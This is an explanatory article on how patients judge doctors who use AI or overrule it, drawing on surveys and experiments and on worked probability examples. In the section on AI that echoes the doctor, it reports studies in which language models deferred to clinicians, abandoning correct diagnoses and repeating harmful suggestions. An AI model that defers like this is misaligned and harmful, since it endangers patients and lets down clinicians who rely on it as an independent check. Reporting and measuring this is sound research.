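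Among US adults, ratings of a doctor who went against the AI fell by the same amount whether the doctor gave a higher or a lower dose than it advised, unlike in the lung scan experiment. A higher dose of chemotherapy is dangerous in itself, while another scan seems harmless, so people may penalize a doctor for disagreeing when that appears to put the patient at risk. That would also explain why they disliked undercalls in cancer screening. The German results are less consistent, and chance could account for the drops of 0.07 and 0.24.

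Tacconelli and colleagues describe the US result as a successful replication. The pattern did hold, but the penalty shrank to about a third of its former size, from 1.22 points to 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or more used to doctors overruling it. The samples may also have differed, since each team excluded many participants for failing attention or comprehension checks (about a third in 2020 and nearly half of the US adults in 2023). Either way, a penalty measured in one year may not be the same size in another. All of these answers also predate the current generation of models.

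Hindsight accounts for some of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI in these experiments too. The patient always came to harm, so a doctor who had rejected the AI's advice seemed to have turned down the correct treatment, while a doctor who had followed it had made the same mistake as the AI.

### What a careful doctor might do about it

Radiologists who know of these results have a reason to go along with an AI's alarm. If they dismiss a false alarm, their patient may trust them less, and few people will ever notice that they were right. If they dismiss a real one, a jury may well hold it against them. Ordering another scan avoids both outcomes, but it causes the patient worry and discomfort and sometimes costs them money. Baird makes this argument in the release on the *Nature Health* experiment, and Bernstein warns of more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to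 protect themselves.

Nobody has yet shown how often this happens. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist on AI and malpractice in fields such as radiology, so doctors are responding to a risk that courts have hardly defined. Doctors are worried enough that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

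## Does a doctor lose trust simply by using AI?

In the lung scan and biopsy experiments, the AI's particular result turned people against the doctor's advice. But patients may also think less of a doctor for using AI at all, before they hear the result. In the Penn State experiment, asking CareBot may have looked like a shortcut regardless of its answer.

Any harm to a doctor's image from simply using AI would be the same after either verdict, so it can't explain why Dr. Alex seemed lazier after one verdict than the other. Measuring that harm requires a comparison group whose doctor doesn't consult AI, and the Penn State experiment may not have had one. Other researchers have compared doctors who use AI with doctors who don't.

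### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, showed 1,762 US adults a doctor's profile. (This is a different Chen from Cheng Chen, who led the Penn State experiment.) Each person read one of four randomly assigned versions, which differed only in their information about AI in diagnosis. People then rated how much they trusted the doctor and whether they would seek the doctor's help, using five-point scales that the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1.

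| Profile | People | Average score (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor does not use AI | 435 | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 421 | 0.50 |
| Moderate use of AI | 481 | 0.34 |
| Extensive use of AI | 425 | 0.30 |

Most of the drop in the score came from mentioning AI use at all. The score fell by 0.16 between no mention and moderate use, and by another 0.04 between moderate and extensive use. Advertising moderate rather than extensive AI use therefore seems to hardly help a doctor.

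The penalty was also large. After adjusting for differences in people's backgrounds, Chen and Cui report that AI assistance had standardized effects (β) of −0.45 on intention to seek help, −0.40 on trust in the doctor as a professional and −0.33 on trust in the doctor as a person. For two groups of similar size, these correspond to gaps of roughly 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 standard deviations, using the approximation 2β/√(1−β²). In the lung scan experiment, an undercall lowered ratings of the radiologist by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

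Doctors who rejected AI did better than doctors who didn't mention it. One explanation is that people who read nothing about AI suspected that the doctor might use it. A score of 0.50 is what we would expect if they put the chance of moderate use at 45%, since 0.55 × 0.63 + 0.45 × 0.34 = 0.50. Many real patients are unsure too. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) highlights Pew figures in which 16% of US adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had and 46% didn't know. Another explanation is that a promise not to use AI works like a "no added sugar" label, which makes jam more attractive even to shoppers who hadn't been thinking about sugar.

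Doctors would avoid much of the loss of trust by not telling patients they use AI, but patients want to know. In a Pew Research Center survey, at least eight in ten adults wanted to be told when AI is used for things that can directly affect their care, such as analyzing scans or diagnosing conditions.

Moritz Reis and colleagues have found the penalty twice with advertisements for invented family doctors. The first was the experiment with 1,276 adults in which any mention of AI made a doctor seem less competent. According to Rural Health Info Center's *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests*, the doctors also seemed less trustworthy and empathetic. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second experiment. The researchers recruited 1,030 US adults in November 2025 and told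 them they were helping to choose an advertisement for a medical practice. Each person saw three advertisements, which either all said that the practice uses AI tools for diagnostics and therapy or all said that it never does.

The doctors who used AI did worse on all ten measures. For perceived competence, the gap was about 0.47 standard deviations. The researchers report each result as an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With two groups of similar size, the gap in standard deviations is about 2√(F/df), where df is close to the number of participants. For perceived competence, this is 2 × √(57.3/1022) = 0.47.

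| Measure | Gap between doctors who use AI and doctors who never do, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Would follow the treatment plan | 0.57 lower |
| Would choose the doctor for the next appointment | 0.56 lower |
| Would book again after one visit | 0.53 lower |
| Would recommend the doctor | 0.49 lower |
| Competence | 0.47 lower |
| Warmth | 0.39 lower |
| Minutes they would travel | 0.35 lower |
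| Would ask another doctor for a second opinion | 0.35 higher |
| Days they would wait | 0.29 lower |
| Money they would pay | 0.22 lower |

Because the comparison was with doctors who never use AI, some of these gaps may reflect credit for avoiding AI rather than a penalty for using it. In Chen and Cui's experiment, the gap between explicit non-use and moderate use was 0.29, of which 0.13 was the difference between explicit non-use and not mentioning AI. If the same proportion applied here, the gap of 0.56 in choosing the doctor would shrink to about 0.31 against a doctor who didn't mention AI. That would still be a real disadvantage, even though participants viewed AI fairly positively overall.

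Reis and colleagues suggest that people take AI use as a sign that the doctor is "outsourcing" clinical judgment. This is very close to the perceived laziness in the Penn State experiment, and it would not depend on the AI's verdict. But Reis and colleagues didn't ask about laziness or test their explanation, and an advertisement that praises AI may put people off for other reasons. For example, some readers may find it odd for a family doctor to advertise software.

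### Are younger patients harsher?

People under 45 penalized doctors more than older people did for using AI, on every measure except asking for a second opinion from another doctor. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and so are more aware of its faults.

This result needs confirmation. The researchers hadn't planned to look for it and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. Chen and Cui had a larger sample and found much the same penalty across ages. The pattern did hold on nine of the ten measures, which is some evidence for it, but the measures overlap a good deal. For example, someone who wouldn't choose a doctor is unlikely to recommend that doctor to a friend.

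Knowing about AI and using it may also have opposite effects. In Chen and Cui's data, the penalty was smaller among people who used AI more often and larger among people who said they knew more about it, though the second pattern could easily be chance (p = .08). The effect of frequent use was modest, and even people who used AI a lot still penalized doctors for using it. If the researchers standardized their measure of use, someone one standard deviation above average would show a penalty of about 0.45 − 0.09 = 0.36, or four-fifths of the typical one.

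Clinics therefore can't count on the penalty fading as a generation used to AI grows older. In the Pew survey of June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues found that young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. The penalty could still fade for other reasons, such as patients having good experiences with doctors who use AI.

### What the AI does, and when the doctor consults it

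An advertisement gives patients almost no idea of how the doctor uses AI. Insa Schaffernak and colleagues described that use to participants in two experiments in Germany, reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. The 489 and 570 participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor, including an emergency with a detached retina and a check-up for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

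In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in pictures of the retina, while in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output alongside the pictures or only after forming an opinion. The descriptions left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor, so any change in trust came from how the doctor used the AI. People rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

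| How the doctor used AI | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlighted features, alongside the doctor's reading | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI highlighted features, after the doctor's own opinion | Not tested | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, alongside the doctor's reading | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, after the doctor's own opinion | Not tested | 5.35 |

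People trusted the doctor less when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had reached one, but not when it highlighted features. In the second experiment, they trusted a doctor with a highlighting tool more than a doctor with no AI. Patients may see such a tool as a better magnifying glass that leaves the thinking to the doctor.

When the doctor formed an opinion first, the gap between the two kinds of AI shrank from 0.64 points (5.51 − 4.87) to 0.19 (5.54 − 5.35), a statistically significant reduction (p = .007). The gap may not have disappeared entirely, though. The remaining 0.19 has a margin of error of about 0.22 either way, so the true gap could be anything from zero to about 0.4 points.

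Participants' written comments help explain why the order mattered. Many worried that an AI's suggestion would bias the doctor, and several wanted the doctor to state a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on the AI's recommendation just to get through the day's work. That participant came close to describing a lazy doctor without having heard any verdict from the AI.

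Dr. Alex also made a judgment before consulting CareBot, so the German evidence suggests that the consultation itself should have reduced trust in Dr. Alex only slightly, if at all. This makes it less likely that AI use alone explains the Penn State results, and more likely that CareBot's verdict mattered.

Schaffernak and colleagues didn't measure perceived laziness, so that question remains open. A patient could trust a carefully checked diagnosis and still suspect that the doctor was saving effort. The German participants never learned what the AI had found, so they could imagine that it had caught something. Participants who heard CareBot agree with Dr. Alex knew that it had added nothing to the recommendation, and may have wondered why the doctor had consulted it.

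The tasks also differed, since recommending therapy takes more individual attention than finding damage in a picture of the retina. In the second experiment, people worried more that the doctor would ignore their individual circumstances when an AI suggested a diagnosis alongside the doctor's reading (3.46 out of 7) than when there was no AI (2.93). When the doctor made a judgment before consulting the AI, the worry fell to 3.07. Judging first might help less in a conversation about stress, where there is no scan to read.

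Most participants were working people studying part-time, with an average age of about 25, so the results may not hold for older patients. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered what the AI had done or when, about a fifth of participants in the second experiment. Including them made little difference to the results. But if so many people miss the order when they read about it, patients in a clinic may miss it too unless the doctor points it out.

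Doctors judge one another in a similar way. *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a physician who used AI as a main tool as less skilled than one who avoided it. Using AI only to verify a decision reduced the penalty, but physicians who used no AI still got the best ratings. Clinicians know much better than patients what checking involves, so a layperson's misunderstanding can't explain the remaining penalty.

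### When every choice includes AI

A study by Ana Bracic of Michigan State University and her colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, seems to point the other way. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imagined medical visits in December 2024. The visits varied in six features, including the AI's accuracy and whether a clinician was present. Each person judged 12 visits, for a total of 36,000 observations.

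Accuracy mattered most. People were up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed at least as well as medical specialists, and 18.4% more likely if a clinician was present. They also preferred AI that was approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, certified by the Mayo Clinic or validated by a local hospital, and AI trained on representative data.

Figures like these are usually percentage points. If these are, and half of the visits included a clinician, people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. The two rates must average 50% because people picked one visit from every pair.

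The study also can't show that people welcome AI, because every visit included it and nobody could choose a doctor working alone. Bracic and colleagues measured what makes medical AI more acceptable, while Chen and Cui measured whether people prefer a doctor without it, so both findings can be right.

Doubts about the AI's accuracy may explain part of the penalty in the advertisements. Participants in both advertising experiments apparently weren't told how good the doctor's AI was, so they had to guess. Someone who pictured a chatbot that invents facts would have good reason to avoid the doctor. Researchers could test this by adding a line about the AI's accuracy to half of the advertisements and seeing how much of the penalty remained.

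A clinician's presence may also reassure people more than it should. Nicholson Price, a law professor who co-wrote the study, warns that clinicians won't always have the training, time or skill to oversee AI at each visit. Patients who choose a visit because a doctor is there presumably expect the doctor to check the AI, but the doctor may not have time.

### Why surveys of comfort disagree

In 2026 surveys, the share of Americans comfortable with AI in their care ranged from a quarter to more than half. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, report the lowest figure. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly half of people were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI instead of independent judgment (Medical Economics, 2026). Pew's question was about a provider who "relied on" AI (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew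 survey finds*, 2026).

| Survey | What people considered | Comfortable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | About 25% |
| Pew | A provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
| Annenberg | AI playing a role in clinical decisions | About a third |
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half |

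The Gallup question produced the most comfort even though it gives AI the largest role, that of making the decisions. It is also the only one of the four questions in which a clinician is sure to have the last word. To "rely on" AI suggests that the doctor accepts whatever it produces, so a patient could consistently be uncomfortable with that and still be comfortable with AI decisions that a clinician can overrule.

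Opinion can't have changed enough between Pew's June survey and Gallup's November report to explain a difference of more than 20 points. The surveys may differ in who took part and which answers they offered, which could explain some of it. But the German experiments also found that people minded AI less when the doctor's own judgment was secure, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of it.

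Doctors may take the wrong lesson from the Gallup or Pew result alone. A clinic that read only the Gallup result might advertise its AI and lose patients, because an advertisement doesn't show the doctor reviewing the AI's work. If it read only the Pew result, it might hide a tool that patients would have accepted after a sentence of explanation. Vaidya reports that patients are more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume.

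### Patients who bring AI themselves

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* supports a narrower claim than some October 2026 reports of the study, which said that patients who use AI trust their doctors more. Wuyao Ding and Junxiu Wang interviewed 48 people in China and then surveyed 546 others, all of whom had used AI for a health question and seen a health professional within six months.

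People who thought the AI's explanations were good tended to trust physicians more. The researchers traced this link through two routes, using five-point scales. People who rated the AI one point higher scored 0.69 points higher on feeling that it had confirmed the physician's diagnosis. Each point of confirmation was associated with 0.15 points more trust, so this route accounts for 0.69 × 0.15 = 0.10 points. The other route was understanding the diagnosis better, which accounts for 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13 points. The two routes add up to 0.23 points, a small difference.

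Everyone in the survey used AI, so it can't show whether users trust their doctors more than non-users do. It compares people who liked the AI's answers with people who liked them less. People who rate one thing generously often rate other things generously too, which would produce a link between AI quality and trust even if neither affected the other. The AI session and the visit to the doctor also didn't have to concern the same illness, so a person might have asked AI about a rash in September and seen a doctor about back pain in November.

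The link is still believable, since a patient who understands a diagnosis has a reason to think better of whoever made it. But Ding and Wang studied an AI that helps the patient follow the doctor's thinking, while the advertisements describe an AI that may do some of that thinking, and people could easily welcome the first use and resent the second.

### How much the patient knows about the doctor

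Doctors tend to lose the most trust for using AI when people know the least about how they used it. The table shows results from several experiments, converted to standard deviations.

| Experiment | What people knew | Compared with | Effect on the doctor or the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and Cui | The doctor uses AI in diagnosis | No mention of AI, or explicit non-use | 0.7 to 0.9 lower trust |
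| Reis and colleagues, 2026 | The practice uses AI for diagnostics and therapy | A practice that never uses AI | 0.5 lower competence, 0.4 lower warmth |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | AI suggested a diagnosis alongside the doctor's reading | No AI | 0.3 lower trust |
| Schaffernak and colleagues | AI suggested a diagnosis after the doctor's own opinion | No AI | 0.2 higher trust, possibly by chance |
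| Madanay and colleagues | The AI and the radiologist read the scan the same way | Radiologist alone | No clear difference |

These experiments also differ in country, illness and wording, so the amount of information may not be what matters. It could matter because one line about AI is a large part of what people know about a doctor when they have seen only an advertisement, while people who have read about an examination, a scan and a diagnosis have other things to judge by.

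The patient's need for help probably also matters. In the second advertising experiment, willingness to follow the doctor's advice fell more than any other measure. In the first German experiment, it hardly changed (5.55 without AI and 5.42 when the AI suggested a diagnosis). People reading an advertisement had no medical problem and could easily imagine going to another doctor, while the German participants had just imagined learning that something was wrong with their eyes.

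A doctor the patient already knows should be at even less risk of losing trust by using AI. In the Annenberg survey that Medical Economics describes, 90% of people had confidence in their own doctors, even though only about a third were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports what patients said about whether a physician should mention using AI. One compared the physician to a plumber, whose choice of tools doesn't interest him, and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

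In the experiments, by contrast, the doctors were strangers. Schaffernak and colleagues set the visits in new clinics or said the regular doctor was away, so that people's feelings about their real doctors wouldn't affect the answers. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the feelings most patients would rely on. A clinic could get closer to real behavior by mentioning its AI tools on a random half of its appointment reminders and counting how many new and returning patients cancel.

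## When should an AI's agreement or disagreement change a patient's mind?

Patients may have good reason to trust a doctor less after an AI disagrees. If the AI is often right, its disagreement should make them less sure of the doctor's advice. Losing trust is a mistake if the AI's verdict carries no information, or if the patient loses more trust than the information justifies.

CareBot's verdict probably gave participants no evidence about whether CBT suited them. If the Penn State researchers assigned the verdict at random, CareBot would have rejected CBT for some participants no matter what they had told Dr. Alex. But participants couldn't have known this, so it was reasonable for them to take the verdict seriously.

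### Two possible answers and two independent advisers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a bone is broken, and the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong.

In 100 such cases, the doctor and the AI are both right in 72 (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong in 2 (0.2 × 0.1). Because there are only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 74 cases, and the doctor is right in 72 of those, or 97%. They disagree in the other 26. The doctor is right in 8 of those (0.8 × 0.1) and the AI in 18 (0.2 × 0.9), so the doctor's chance of being right falls to 31%.

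If the AI, like the doctor, is right only 80% of the time, agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right to 94% (64/68), and disagreement lowers it to 50% (16/32). If the AI is right half the time, the chance stays at 80% whether or not it agrees, and only then should the patient ignore it entirely.

With the more accurate AI, agreement raises the doctor's 80% chance of being right by 17 points, and disagreement lowers it by 49. Disagreement has the larger effect because the patient already expected the two to agree, and so learns little when they do. It was therefore partly sensible for people in the lung scan experiment to give the radiologist no credit for the AI's agreement but to mind an undercall. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why they seemed to mind an overcall so much less.

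### Doubting the advice and doubting the doctor

The 31% is the chance that the doctor is right *this time*. The patient's opinion of the doctor's general ability should change much less.

Suppose a patient thinks their doctor is equally likely to be excellent (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right 70% of the time). An AI that is right 90% of the time will disagree with an excellent doctor in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and with a mediocre one in 34% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9). After one disagreement, the chance that the doctor is excellent falls from 50% to 18/(18 + 34), or 35%. The patient should then expect the doctor to have a 77% chance of being right about the next question (0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 70), down from 80%.

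A single disagreement should therefore reduce the patient's belief in the advice by 49 points and their belief in the doctor's ability by about 3 points. After five disagreements in a row, however, the chance that the doctor is excellent would fall to 4%.

The women in the Milan mammogram study lowered their trust in the radiologist by 17 points out of 100 after imagining one disagreement between the radiologist and the AI. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, but the drop looks like an overreaction if the women were rating the radiologist's skill, and less like one if they were thinking of that particular report.

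### Why a doctor can be right when a better AI sounds the alarm

When a disease is rare, most alarms are false, even if the AI is better than the doctor at finding it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer. The doctor finds 8 of the cancers and the AI finds 9, and each clears 90% of the healthy scans. Their errors are again independent, both among the cancers and among the healthy scans.

The doctor clears 2 scans with cancer and 891 without, so a patient the doctor clears has about a 0.2% chance of cancer. On average, the AI flags 1.8 of those 2 cancers and 89.1 of the 891 healthy scans. Among patients whom the doctor clears and the AI flags, the chance of cancer is therefore 1.8/90.9, or 2%, and the doctor is right about the other 98%.

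Cancer is still about nine times as likely after the AI's alarm as it was before. That may justify another scan, but a patient would be wrong to conclude that the radiologist probably missed a cancer.

### An AI that echoes the doctor

The weakest assumption in these examples is that the AI and the doctor make errors independently. Suppose the AI repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases, and in the rest forms its own opinion and is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the AI repeats the doctor's answer in 50, and the doctor is right in 40 of those. In the other 50, they agree in 37, and the doctor is right in 36 of those. The doctor is therefore right in 76 of 87 agreements, so agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 80% to only 87%, instead of 97%.

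Disagreement is as informative as before. The AI and the doctor now disagree in only 13 cases, but the doctor is still right in 31% of them (4 cases). An AI that tends to echo the doctor disagrees only when it has assessed the case independently, so a patient should discount its agreement but not its disagreement.

| How the AI reaches its verdict | Chance the doctor is right after agreement | Chance the doctor is right after disagreement | How often they disagree |
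| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, right 90% of the time | 97% | 31% | 26% |
| Independently, right 80% of the time | 94% | 50% | 32% |
| By tossing a coin | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Repeats the doctor half the time, otherwise right 90% of the time | 87% | 31% | 13% |

Language models echo a doctor's opinion when they are shown it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked alone, then saw an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps and was told to do its own analysis. The share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

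Some of that increase is useful, because a model may recognize a good idea. But Lopez and colleagues also showed the models a list from an imagined clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. Fourteen of the 21 versions then became significantly less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their own lists. Models also repeated some of the clinician's harmful suggestions. GPT-4o, an older model, repeated 78% of those that reviewers thought could lead to a patient's death, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

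When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the correct one 97% of the time, while versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length did so about 6% or 7% of the time. Those versions were also hard to correct when they were wrong. An AI's agreement therefore means more if the model rarely changes its answer under pushback, but such a model is also more likely to persist in a mistaken objection. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure largely restored the models' lost accuracy, and newer models may need this less.

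The order of opinions matters here too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. Listing a diagnosis is weaker than endorsing it, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

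Patients seem to prefer that the doctor form an opinion before consulting the AI, as the German eye experiments found. This keeps the AI from influencing the doctor's judgment, but the doctor's opinion can then influence the AI. A clinic can avoid both problems by having the doctor decide first and then giving the AI only the facts of the case. If CareBot had been a real adviser, Dr. Alex would have asked it about a recommendation that had already been made, so its agreement would have deserved less weight.

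### A doctor who echoes the AI

If the doctor sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, the patient hears one opinion twice. A doctor who always copied an AI that is right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, rather than the 97% that agreement between two independent opinions would justify.

Even doctors with training in AI are open to this influence. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could consult it about six written cases. Those whose AI advice was accurate throughout averaged 84.9% on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases.

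Doctors can also be slow to notice that an AI is wrong, even when their own patients' results show it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labeled half of them highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians learned each patient's outcome right after deciding on treatment, but generally went on trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that either.

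Experience somewhat reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions on radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

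These doctors were all working on test cases. A trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that specialists copied the assessments of a chatbot that patients had used before the visit. The researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. Doctors may be more independent with a patient in front of them, or that chatbot may have been less persuasive than advice designed to mislead.

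### How accurate is AI beside doctors, and how often do they differ?

The closest evidence from real consultations comes from a virtual urgent care clinic in the US. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits from the summer of 2024 for complaints such as coughs, urinary infections and sore eyes. An AI questioned each patient by text and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the suggestions.

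The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 57% of visits. Experienced doctors rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' in 67%. They rated the AI's recommendations potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' in 4.6%. The AI followed guidelines more closely and was better at ordering the right tests. The physicians did better when they could see the problem themselves or when patients changed their story between the questionnaire and the video call.

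This comparison may favor the AI. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. The researchers also left out 133 visits in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to give full recommendations. But the system is more than two years old, and current models may well do better.

These results also give a rough test of whether the AI and the physicians erred independently. The graders considered both sets of recommendations optimal in 58.3% of visits, only the AI's in 18.8%, only the physician's in 8.8% and neither in about 14%. If the errors had been independent, both sets would have been suboptimal in 7.5% of visits (0.229 × 0.329). This happened nearly twice as often, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Some physicians may also have followed a poor suggestion from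 the AI.

If we treat "optimal" as the right answer and assume there was only one wrong answer, agreement would raise the chance that the physician was right from 67% to 81% (58.3/72.4). If the physician's and the AI's errors had been independent, agreement would have raised that chance to 87%. In the visits where only one of the two was optimal, the physician was the optimal one 32% of the time, almost the same as in the first worked example.

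AI's accuracy compared with doctors' varies a lot from task to task, so a patient who hears that "AI beats doctors" still doesn't know whether the AI they consulted is better at the task in question. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87% on the written cases, and physicians with their usual resources averaged 75%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. But in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a trial on tests of the electrical activity in muscles, the AI alone scored 0.70 out of 1 and physicians scored 0.94.

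Disagreement between AI and doctors is common, although the rate depends on how disagreement is defined. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, reports on 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which doctors could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compares an AI's diagnoses from ear images with those of professors and trainee doctors.

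| Setting | What counts as disagreement | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual urgent care | Any difference in diagnosis, prescriptions, tests or referrals | 43% |
| Virtual primary care | The doctor didn't choose the AI's top diagnosis | 39% |
| Virtual primary care | The doctor's diagnosis wasn't on the AI's list | 16% |
| Ear images | The doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's | 38% |

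A doctor who told patients about every difference between their own recommendations and the AI's might have to explain a difference in two of every five visits. Many of these differences would be small, such as an extra lab test. In about a quarter of visits in the urgent care study, graders rated either the doctor's or the AI's recommendations higher and considered at least one of the two sets inadequate or harmful. They preferred the AI's recommendations in 64% of those visits.

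When doctors in the ear study reconsidered, they changed to the AI's answer in 79% of the 499 disagreements, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right only 32% of the time. By comparison, their first diagnosis was right in at most 46 of the 499 disagreements, or 9%, so they had some sense of when to resist. A disagreement that remains after the doctor has reconsidered should therefore worry a patient less than one the doctor has not yet considered. Still, the AI was usually the better guide to these images, and trainees accounted for most of the disagreements.

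### A scan has one right answer, but a choice of therapy may have several

If two advisers disagree about whether a bone is broken, one of them must be wrong. But when they recommend different treatments, both can often be right. For everyday stress, for example, one could recommend CBT and the other regular exercise.

Suppose there are five options, three of them sound. The doctor picks a sound option 80% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to pick any of the sound options or any of the unsound ones. In 100 cases, they pick the same sound option 24 times (100 × 0.8 × 0.9 / 3) and the same unsound option once (100 × 0.2 × 0.1 / 2), so they disagree 75 times. The doctor's choice is sound in 56 of those 75 cases. Disagreement therefore lowers the chance that the doctor's advice is sound from 80% to 75%, compared with a drop to 31% when there were only two possible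 answers.

Doctors vary widely in the treatments they choose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians with identical information about a simulated patient prescribed widely different doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, before they saw any AI advice. An AI's recommendation of yet another dose does not show that any of these physicians was wrong. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, agreement between AI systems and physicians on treatments such as diuretics, antibiotics and breathing support ranged from about 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

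How much an AI's disagreement should matter therefore depends on what it objects to. "I would have chosen something else" should hardly trouble a patient, while "this treatment could harm you" is a claim that is either true or false. CareBot's disagreement about CBT falls somewhere in between, because CBT either will or won't help a given person, but the only way to find out is to try it. It was reasonable for participants to become a little less sure of the recommendation, but CareBot's verdict didn't justify concluding that Dr. Alex was incompetent.

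### Can patients tell good AI advice from bad?

Patients could do better than any of these averages if they could recognize when the AI is wrong, but three large experiments suggest that they mostly can't.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' and rated even the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'.

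Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how such misjudgments affect decisions. They asked 623 laypeople to decide whether each of 12 skin pictures showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged every picture both with and without help from an AI that was right on 10 of the 12. With the AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

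Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, while others also read an explanation by a language model. The explanations made people follow the AI more closely, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

| What the AI provided | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
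| Answer with a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

People who read explanations gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, it would have to be right more than 61% of the time to help them (21.1 / (21.1 + 13.4)).

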